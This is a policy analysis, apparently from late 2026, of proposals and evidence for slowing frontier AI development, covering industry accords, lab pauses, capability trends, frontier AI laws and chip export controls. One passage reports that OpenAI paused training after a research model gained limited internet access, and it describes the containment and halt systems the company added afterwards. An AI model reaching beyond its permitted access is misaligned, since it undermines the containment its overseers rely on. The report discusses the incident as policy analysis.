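Some of Sacks's opponents also reject the waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without it. They are probably right about many safety topics, since labs can share testing methods or warn one another about an incident without discussing how fast to improve their products. An agreement to limit the pace of development is much harder to defend in court. If a statute set the limit, companies would not need an agreement with one another. The antitrust problem is therefore a reason to prefer regulation to a voluntary pact.

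### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces in large part, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

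| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack other systems |
| 2 | An internal team | Checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work |
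| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. According to the text, it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

None of the four layers limits the speed of development. A company could satisfy them all while training larger models as fast as it could and immediately using each one to build the next. Automated research is not among the risks named in the first layer. The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but it requires only an assessment of the company's controls, not employee-level access, and the company finds its own auditor.

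Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

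The regular meetings could still become useful, since they give rivals a forum that the president has approved. But that approval does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. If they agreed at a meeting to slow down, the plaintiffs in California would have better evidence than a set of public posts.

### Whether the market leader should set the pace

Karpf's broader objection is that Amodei runs the company that is winning. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says that the proposals benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic will revise them when they get in its way. For example, Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively.

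A uniform slowdown tends to preserve the labs' ranking, so if every lab waits 90 days, the leader is still ahead afterward. But Amodei's proposed laws would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so smaller developers could use the time to catch up. A pause by the leader also matters more than a pause by any other lab, because the frontier advances just as fast when the fourth-best lab pauses.

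Karpf wrote in September that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That was a harsh reading of an essay that asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and it fits the November proposals even less well, since those would let the government block training. Mowshowitz instead thinks Anthropic's safety practices are so inadequate that getting rivals to copy them does not make up for speeding up the race.

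In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity should decide how fast frontier AI is developed, instead of companies or governments. This would deal with the conflict of interest, but unless governments enforced the assembly's decisions, labs would have no more reason to obey it than to obey each other.

Stock-market listings sharpen the conflict of interest. Karpf argues that Amodei's fears come second to business because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. The company went public on 19 November. According to Basu, its prospectus included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who bought shares expecting that growth have a reason to object to a long slowdown.

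OpenAI postponed its listing, and Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". But at the time it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

Investors may tolerate more caution than critics assume. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when the company announced its 14-day wait and its delayed training run. This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading in a volatile stock, and investors may have concluded that the measures were too small to cost the company much.

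### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its frontier work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). The company did not stop all its training, and it started on a new model on 28 August.

The second pause went further. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rest of the business continued. Brockman signed the White House accord during the pause, on the same day that OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

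By the time training resumed, OpenAI had changed its safety practices. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

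The second pause was a response to a specific failure. It ended when OpenAI was satisfied that it had fixed the problem, and the company did not commit to developing models more slowly afterwards. The new reviews might have a more lasting effect, because staff cannot use a model in their research until it is approved. How much the reviews slow OpenAI depends on how long they take and how often models fail them. OpenAI also showed that a leading lab can interrupt its most important work for eleven days and remain competitive, which weakens the claim that any unilateral stop would ruin a lab's business.

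### Whether the pace fell

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, roughly measures the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record, at 169, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gives the new model's score as 174.

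At 14 points a year, a gain of five points takes about 4.3 months. If GPT-6 Astra was released around the beginning of July, 4.3 months before 9 November, the frontier had kept to its usual pace. A later release would mean that it had sped up. A release at the beginning of September, for example, would imply a rate of about 26 points a year. Epoch AI judged that Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Epoch AI reported that it roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI, which had paused twice, had therefore also gained about five points on its earlier model.

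Progress did not visibly slow in the two months after Amodei's essay, but there was little restraint to measure. Anthropic announced its wait and its delayed training run three weeks after it released Fable 5.2, and much of the work on the November models must have come before the September pledges. OpenAI's pauses totaled about 25 days. Even if they had stopped all of its progress, they would have set it back about one point on the index, and the August pause affected only some reinforcement learning.

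The effects of Anthropic's new measures will also be hard to see. Lifland's modelling suggests that delaying the pretraining run by six weeks puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about a tenth of a point, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait as AI takes over the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These figures are medians of wide distributions, from a model that assumes AI will speed up its own development considerably.

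Two months is also too short to measure a slowdown. On the old trend, the best score rises by 2.3 points in that time, and at half the pace it would rise by about 1.2. Releasing a model a week earlier or later can easily hide a one-point difference. After a year at half the old pace, the best score would be seven points below the trend, a gap much harder to miss.

Even a year of scores would not show what the labs would have done without the pledges. If the whole frontier had been on course to gain 28 points a year, in line with the doubling that METR found at Anthropic, restraint that halved this pace would return it to 14, and nothing would seem to have changed. The index also leaves out models that companies keep for their own use. Embedded evaluators could see those models and how much compute went into the research behind them, so their reports would test the pledges better than public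 scores, if the labs let them publish.

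## The case that limits would push development into secret state programmes

Suppose the labs did slow down, whether by law or by agreement. According to the backfire argument, governments would carry on the work in secret, and the world would be less safe than if the labs had kept going in the open. People usually present this as a single prediction, but it rests on five premises:

1. Limits bind companies and open research before they bind governments.
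2. Governments value the capability too much to give it up.
3. Each government expects its rivals to continue.
4. Governments can hide the work.
5. Hidden work is less safe than open work.

The argument depends on all five assumptions. If limits restrained state projects as firmly as companies, development could not shift from one to the other. A government that saw little value in the capability would not fund a secret programme, and one that trusted its rivals to stop would have much less reason to. A government that could not hide the work would have to race openly or follow the rules. And if secret programmes were safer than commercial labs, pushing the work into them would be an improvement.

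### Why governments would carry on without the labs

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* summarises a September 2023 online debate about pausing AI. One worry was that the companies most concerned about safety would be the most likely to obey, so a poorly enforced pause would mainly hold back the careful ones. The argument that limits would backfire applies the same reasoning to states, because lawmakers tend to write rules for companies. The American proposals for pacing AI development, from the AI Futures Project's compute shares to Amodei's principles for legislation, all focus on companies.

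The White House can already stop a company quickly. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that in June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, fearing that people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law. None of the pacing proposals would give an outside body the same power over a military laboratory. Congress could write one that did, so the premise that only companies could be stopped this way depends on a political choice.

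Governments also have strong reasons to want the technology. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* says a conditional pause would require states to restrain something they "increasingly associate with survival, influence, and military advantage". Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) makes the milder point that governments can hold AI companies to account, but their ambition for national leadership can lead them to favour speed.

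A determined government might start a secret programme even without limits on companies, so the backfire argument also needs a reason why limits would make one more likely. The most plausible reason is that governments now get frontier AI from companies. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes American AI companies as central collaborators in national security, whose models the government is building into its own work. While those models keep improving, the government can buy what it needs. If a law stopped them from improving, an army or intelligence agency that wanted something better would have to build it, and it could hire researchers and take over chips that the law had left idle.

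### Why each government expects the others to continue

A government that stops developing frontier AI has to worry that its rivals have not stopped. The Australian Institute of International Affairs asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was complying, and whether Beijing would stop while American firms were ahead. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, compared the problem to tax havens, which survive because each gains by undercutting other countries, even though governments would collect more tax if none did so. Barnett thinks a country could gain far more by breaking a ban on AI than by being a tax haven.

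Supporters of restraint accept part of this argument. Anthropic wrote in June that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make hard decisions about safety "while under competitive and geopolitical pressures". The Internet Governance Project quotes the statement in its critical commentary *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026).

Events in September 2026 gave the United States and China grounds for suspicion. Trump said that the United States would not slow down. Leicht and Singer note that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run Global Times, that Chinese experts saw both Amodei's appeal and Trump's refusal as ways to contain China. The two governments did discuss AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month.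 Stan (2026) describes these as first talks on the subject in *Xi leaves Washington with trade truce extended to January*. Singer expects that China's position could change if its companies start to find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the incentives may favour cooperation more than they appear to. He thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, where each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In his example, if a country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise that country shapes the world order. If its rival gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival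 shapes the order. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and otherwise the outcome lies somewhere between their two preferences.

A country in this position should rush if its rival is rushing. If extinction counts as 0, the country's own victory as 1, and the shared outcome as halfway between the two countries' victories, then rushing against a slow rival is worth 0.5. Going slowly is worth more as long as the country values its rival's victory above 0.11. A government would still rush only if it considered a rival's victory almost as bad as extinction, or if it did not believe in the danger, and Trump called the warnings a hoax.

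In a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best if they cooperate, expecting the other side to cheat can be enough to make a side cheat. When American officials announce that China will never slow down, they make a Chinese slowdown less likely, because Chinese leaders can reasonably conclude that the United States doesn't plan to slow down either.

### Hiding the work and keeping it safe

One participant in the online discussion of a pause argued that if governments paused only private AI, defence projects would become the frontier in about three years, and any further pause would need a treaty against secret military research. The three-year figure is a guess, but armies do spend large sums on classified research, and outsiders often learn little about the results.

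Frontier AI is harder to hide than most classified research because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's training runs make hiding it look somewhat easier than people had assumed. The most direct evidence on whether it can be hidden comes from past secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes and from research on detecting data centres. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification nascent. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026; not the Barnett of the 2023 debate) thinks governments can still preserve their ability to restrain AI without giving up much, but may not know when they have lost it.

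Better verification would weaken two premises of this argument. A government that can see its rivals' data centres is less likely to miss a hidden project and has less reason to assume that one exists.

The claim that secret work is less safe depends on the comparison. Commercial labs are not very open, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Still, Jacob Coxon could resign and say publicly why, while an employee of a classified programme might go to prison for doing the same. A secret programme would probably also share fewer safety findings and admit fewer outside evaluators. But a state might guard its model weights better than a company does, and it would not have to please investors. Past state programmes can show how often secrecy led to accidents, though none handled anything quite like AI.

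### Versions that need fewer premises

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early and detailed version of this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, her contribution to the 2023 debate. As quoted in *Pause For Thought*, she predicted that illegal labs would appear inside the pausing countries, rent hardware abroad to avoid detection, and put "much less emphasis on safety than legal ones". The least cautious researchers would move to labs in countries that had not paused, or work for them remotely. Governments there would invest in AI while they had the chance to leap ahead. As those countries caught up, the pausing governments would come under pressure to lift the pause quickly.

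Most of the hidden developers in Belrose's account are private companies breaking the law, and the foreign governments recruit openly. She also thought a country might sign an agreement and secretly continue development, which is closer to a secret state programme, but much of her case does not depend on this. She argued that a pause would leave alignment researchers with only weak models to study, much as Amodei now says of the pause proposed in 2023. She also expected chips to keep improving, with performance for a given price doubling every two and a half years. After a ten-year pause, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money, and capabilities might jump as soon as the pause ended.

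AI development can move abroad if one country limits its companies and another welcomes the developers. The move makes AI more dangerous only if the host also has weaker safety rules. Neither outcome requires anyone to hide anything or suspect a rival of cheating.

In 2024, some critics of regulation argued that governments respond to military rivalry and well-organised interest groups, and have little reason to care about dangers that fall mostly on foreigners or arrive after the next election. Campaigners who convince politicians that AI is enormously powerful may therefore get more military AI and rules that protect copyright holders. When Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his warning that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have had the effect on jobs in mind.

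This is a fair warning about what politicians do with advice, but a weaker reason to leave companies unregulated, because armies were already adopting AI without waiting for regulation. People who fear badly run government projects have good reason to want a law that restricts those projects too.

| Premise | Secret state programmes make AI more dangerous | Work moves abroad | Campaigning strengthens the military | The United States loses its lead |
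|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits bind companies first | Needed | Needed, in one country | Needed | Needed, in the United States |
| Governments value the capability too much to give it up | Needed | Needed only of the host | Needed | Needed only of China |
| Each government expects its rivals to continue | Needed | Not needed | Helps | Not needed, but China must in fact continue |
| Governments can hide the work | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
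| Hidden work is less safe than open work | Needed | Not needed, though weaker safety rules abroad would do similar harm | Not needed | Not needed |

### The Trump administration's case against slowing down

The version of this argument with the most political weight is Trump's. In the days after Amodei's September essay, he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also suggested winning would help to deal with the risks. On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

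His officials and allies were less sweeping. Vice President JD Vance said companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). But he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the country ahead of China (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but said losing the edge to China would threaten national security. He later said a moratorium would mean losing that edge, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said labs should answer for what they create, and that it was important to stay ahead.

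Their argument is about losing an open race. It would be just as strong if China announced every training run in advance, so evidence about secret programmes can neither confirm nor refute it. It is still relevant to the backfire argument, because the American government has said publicly that it values the capability too much to slow down. That statement directly supports one premise of the backfire argument and gives China a reason to believe another.

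The effect of a slowdown depends on the size of the US lead over China. In June 2026 Sacks estimated that lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days at every American lab would shorten the lead by about two months, which would leave four to seven months even if China did not slow at all.

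A lead also makes it possible to slow down without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." *Pause For Thought* gives the extreme case, in which the West is about to build dangerous AI, China is two years behind, and the West pauses for just under two years. But nobody knows exactly how long the lead is or when the danger will begin. Trump wants to keep the lead because he thinks most of the danger is imaginary. If he is wrong, it would be better to use part of the lead to work on safety.

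### Whether a long pause would need a police state

Matthew Barnett and Belrose also objected that enforcing very long pauses would give states too much power. Training keeps getting cheaper, so a ban would have to cover smaller and smaller computers. In 2023, Barnett thought developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which then cost around $1 million. He cited an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. At that rate, the $1 million training run would cost about $250 after nine years, even if chips never improved. Barnett argued that stopping everyone who could afford this would probably require a global police state. He granted that an AI catastrophe would be worse, but did not think anyone had shown that one was coming.

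The police-state objection and the fear of secret development cannot both count in full against the same pause, because illegal labs flourish only if enforcement fails, while making it succeed would require a police state. Belrose can still hold both views consistently, because she thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely to work and would oppose one that did.

The objection also doesn't have much force against pacing, or against a pause of a year or two. At Barnett's rate, the cost of training would fall about sixfold in two years, but a frontier model would still need a large data centre. Alexander considered it silly to worry about world dictatorship at all, because global treaties usually go unsigned or do not work. He thought voters who dislike AI might support a ban on frontier models but would turn against it once it interfered with their laptops.

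### Technologies that regulation has slowed

Regulation has often stalled a technology without a police state and without governments reviving it in secret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, and its growing requirements helped make new nuclear plants uneconomical. Weak demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also contributed. No American reactor begun after the late 1970s entered service until July 2023. The economy kept growing, and the government did not set up mass surveillance to find illegal plants.

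The history of nuclear technology also supports the opposing argument. Governments kept building nuclear weapons while regulators were making civil reactors uneconomical. The same AI model can help a company write software and help an army plan an attack, so a law could stall commercial AI without stopping its military development.

Vaccines are a better test of the claim that work moves to laxer countries. Western regulators have made it very hard to run challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. In 2020 Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western regulators did. Yet the best vaccine research stayed in the West, and the main Chinese vaccines proved less effective than the best Western ones. The comparison makes regulation look somewhat better than it should, because Western governments were also spending heavily to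 speed up their own vaccines.

AI research is easier to move than vaccine research, because people can do it remotely and copy the finished model as software. But a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, which gives regulators something to control. Those who doubt that limits would backfire have also pointed out that politicians cannot easily tell AI's promised gains from the hype around other technologies, so they might not defy a ban to get them. This argument has been less persuasive since an American president declared that whoever wins AI wins.

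### Whether the argument would rule out all arms control

The same premises apply to nuclear weapons, which governments have restrained by treaty. States wanted them, feared that their rivals were building them and could hide much of the work. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim replied to Belrose that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that none had yet led to global tyranny. He thought fewer states had nuclear weapons because of arms-control agreements, and he also cited the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But he conceded to another participant, Gerald Monroe, that the nuclear comparison made a full moratorium look harder than he had argued.

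Belrose thinks the temptation to cheat would be greater with AI because it would be worth far more than any earlier weapon. Limits can still do more good than harm even if some cheating occurs. Suppose they remove a share *f* of the danger from open development, but have a probability *p* of causing a secret programme that carries *k* times the original danger. On average, limits increase the danger only if *p* × *k* is greater than *f*.

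The premise about safety determines *k*, and the other four determine *p*. If each of those four has an independent 80% chance of being true, *p* is about 41%. Limits that removed 40% of the danger would then backfire if the secret programme was about as dangerous as all the open development had been. If each premise has a 60% chance, *p* falls to 13%, and the secret programme would have to be about three times as dangerous for the limits to backfire. These percentages are illustrative, and the premises are not independent. A government that values AI highly will tend to assume that its rivals do too, which makes *p* higher than the multiplication suggests. But a new state programme might start well behind the labs, with fewer chips and less experienced staff. *p* should also exclude any programme the government would have started anyway.

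## Whether laws and chip export controls have slowed AI development

Some of the rules that people call brakes on AI are already in force. The European Union and California regulate the developers of large models, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The United States also restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent. Only the chip controls are meant to slow AI development, and they target labs in China, a rival of the United States.

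### Three laws for frontier developers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a developer can try to rebut the presumption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

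| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft, keep technical documents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers | A published framework and reports much like California's, overseen by a new state office |
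| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Limit on the speed of development | None | None | None |

Like the White House accord, the three laws leave companies free to train and use new models as fast as they like. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but such an order only stops its sale in Europe. A model used only for a lab's own research would probably fall outside the Act, which also exempts military and national-security systems.

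The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a limit on the speed of AI development. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, and Meta refused. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it decides how strict its promise is.

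SB 53 works in a similar way. It requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, so if a company had promised to stop training at some level of danger, California could fine it for carrying on. But the company could rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 chip. At that price, a $1 million fine is less than the cost of renting 1,000 of the chips for six days.

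New York came closest to a real prohibition. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it to be close to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. Even the original ban would have applied only to releasing a model, not to training one.

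The American thresholds may also miss many important models. If Kaplan's figures count everything that SB 53 counts, including later modifications to a model, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell short of 10^26 operations, so they were not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic would not have had to publish the report that the law requires when a frontier model is released. Nearly all of them probably exceed the EU's lower threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, which gives the state a chance to fix this.

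SB 53 requires large developers to give California summaries of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This gives the state government some information about a stage of development that customers never see, but it won't slow automated research.

### Late releases in Europe

The best-known effect of European regulation is that Europeans get some products late. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 and to the EU in July. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU about eleven weeks later. Meta's September 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU.

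These delays are weak evidence about the effects of the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Google and Meta were mainly in dispute with European regulators over personal data. The delays are even weaker evidence about the speed of development, because in each case the company had already trained the model and was offering it elsewhere. A late European release could slow research only indirectly, by depriving the company of some revenue and usage data.

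Nobody seems to have measured how much research time frontier developers have lost to the three laws. The overall pace of progress gives a rough upper bound on the laws' effect. The EU duties and SB 53 both started during the period covered by the trend since September 2024 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the best model of November 2026 scored above that trend. If the laws had halved the pace, the effect would probably be visible by now, but a slowdown of 10%, or 1.4 points a year, would be too small to see.

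Companies' own records could help show how much the laws have slowed development. Embedded evaluators could compare when a model finished training with when staff and customers were allowed to use it, and ask what caused each delay. They could also record how many researchers and chips went into tests that the company would not have run without the laws. New York's RAISE Act offers another test when it takes effect in January, because a company that has prepared for SB 53 should have very little left to do.

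Another sign that laws have slowed AI development would be a cluster of training runs just below a legal compute threshold. Anthropic's runs are probably not an example, since better algorithms can explain their size and the company supported SB 53. It would also make no sense for the company to weaken its flagship model to avoid publishing a report.

President Trump nevertheless treats state AI laws as a serious obstacle. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. If courts struck down SB 53 and RAISE, frontier development would hardly speed up, since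 neither law does much to slow it, but the public would lose the incident reports and whistleblower protections.

### Chip controls since October 2022

The United States began its broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded set levels of both computing speed and data transfer to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections but much the same computing speed. The department restricted those too in October 2023, but Chinese labs had already bought many of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and built its R1 reasoning model on top of it.

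The US government has since both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, but it said in July that it would grant one. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and covered some model weights. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, then repealed most of it in November 2026, including the category for model weights.

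The same November rule closed the largest legal gap in the controls. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and send its training jobs over the internet. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

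"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their top speed, that many H100s would need about 13 months for a training run of 10^25 operations and more than ten years for one of 10^26. The chips that a Chinese lab may rent at one site without a licence are therefore too few to train a frontier model from scratch, though the lab could still run experiments on them. It might also rent from several data centres, because the rule combines their processing performance only if their operators have linked them to work as one.

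### How many chips reached China anyway

Export controls slow a rival only to the extent that they keep chips from it. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the equivalent number of H100s could be higher.

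Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of the difference arises because China lists the country where goods were made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships them to, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in the Chinese figures. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000. Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much, and put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The statistics are stronger evidence of a large indirect trade than of how many restricted chips it includes.

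In *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, Ferreira (2026) reports the US government's allegation that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds. To buy the chips, Moonshot would have had to get round Chinese import controls as well as American export controls, because Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips. Some of China's chip shortage is therefore the result of Beijing's policy rather than Washington's.

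Supplies had begun to tighten before the new rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. Outside China, the B300's rental price fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, while Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Rising prices in China and falling prices elsewhere suggest that the restriction is working, though a few weeks of prices in a volatile market are weak evidence.

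Even a strict rule would leave gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of China's lag differ mostly because they measure different things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best proprietary models on sale. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic had reached that level 93 days earlier with Claude Fable 5.1. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

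The gap is larger in some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open model for cyber tasks, from the Chinese company Z.AI, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that British and American government testers in July gave Kimi K3 an overall cyber score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Cyber skills matter more than average performance to governments that worry about military use.

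Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind US models in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. These percentages depend heavily on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 8% behind in December on Raschka's index. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the best models.

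Chinese labs have been catching up with American ones when the gap is measured in days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. This does not show that export controls failed, because each day of lag represents more progress when the frontier moves faster. If American labs now improve twice as fast as they did in early 2025, as METR found at Anthropic, a 64-day gap contains about as much progress as a 128-day gap did then. On that assumption, Chinese labs are about as far behind in capability as they were in early 2025. The real gap is probably longer than any of these figures because American labs also have unreleased models.

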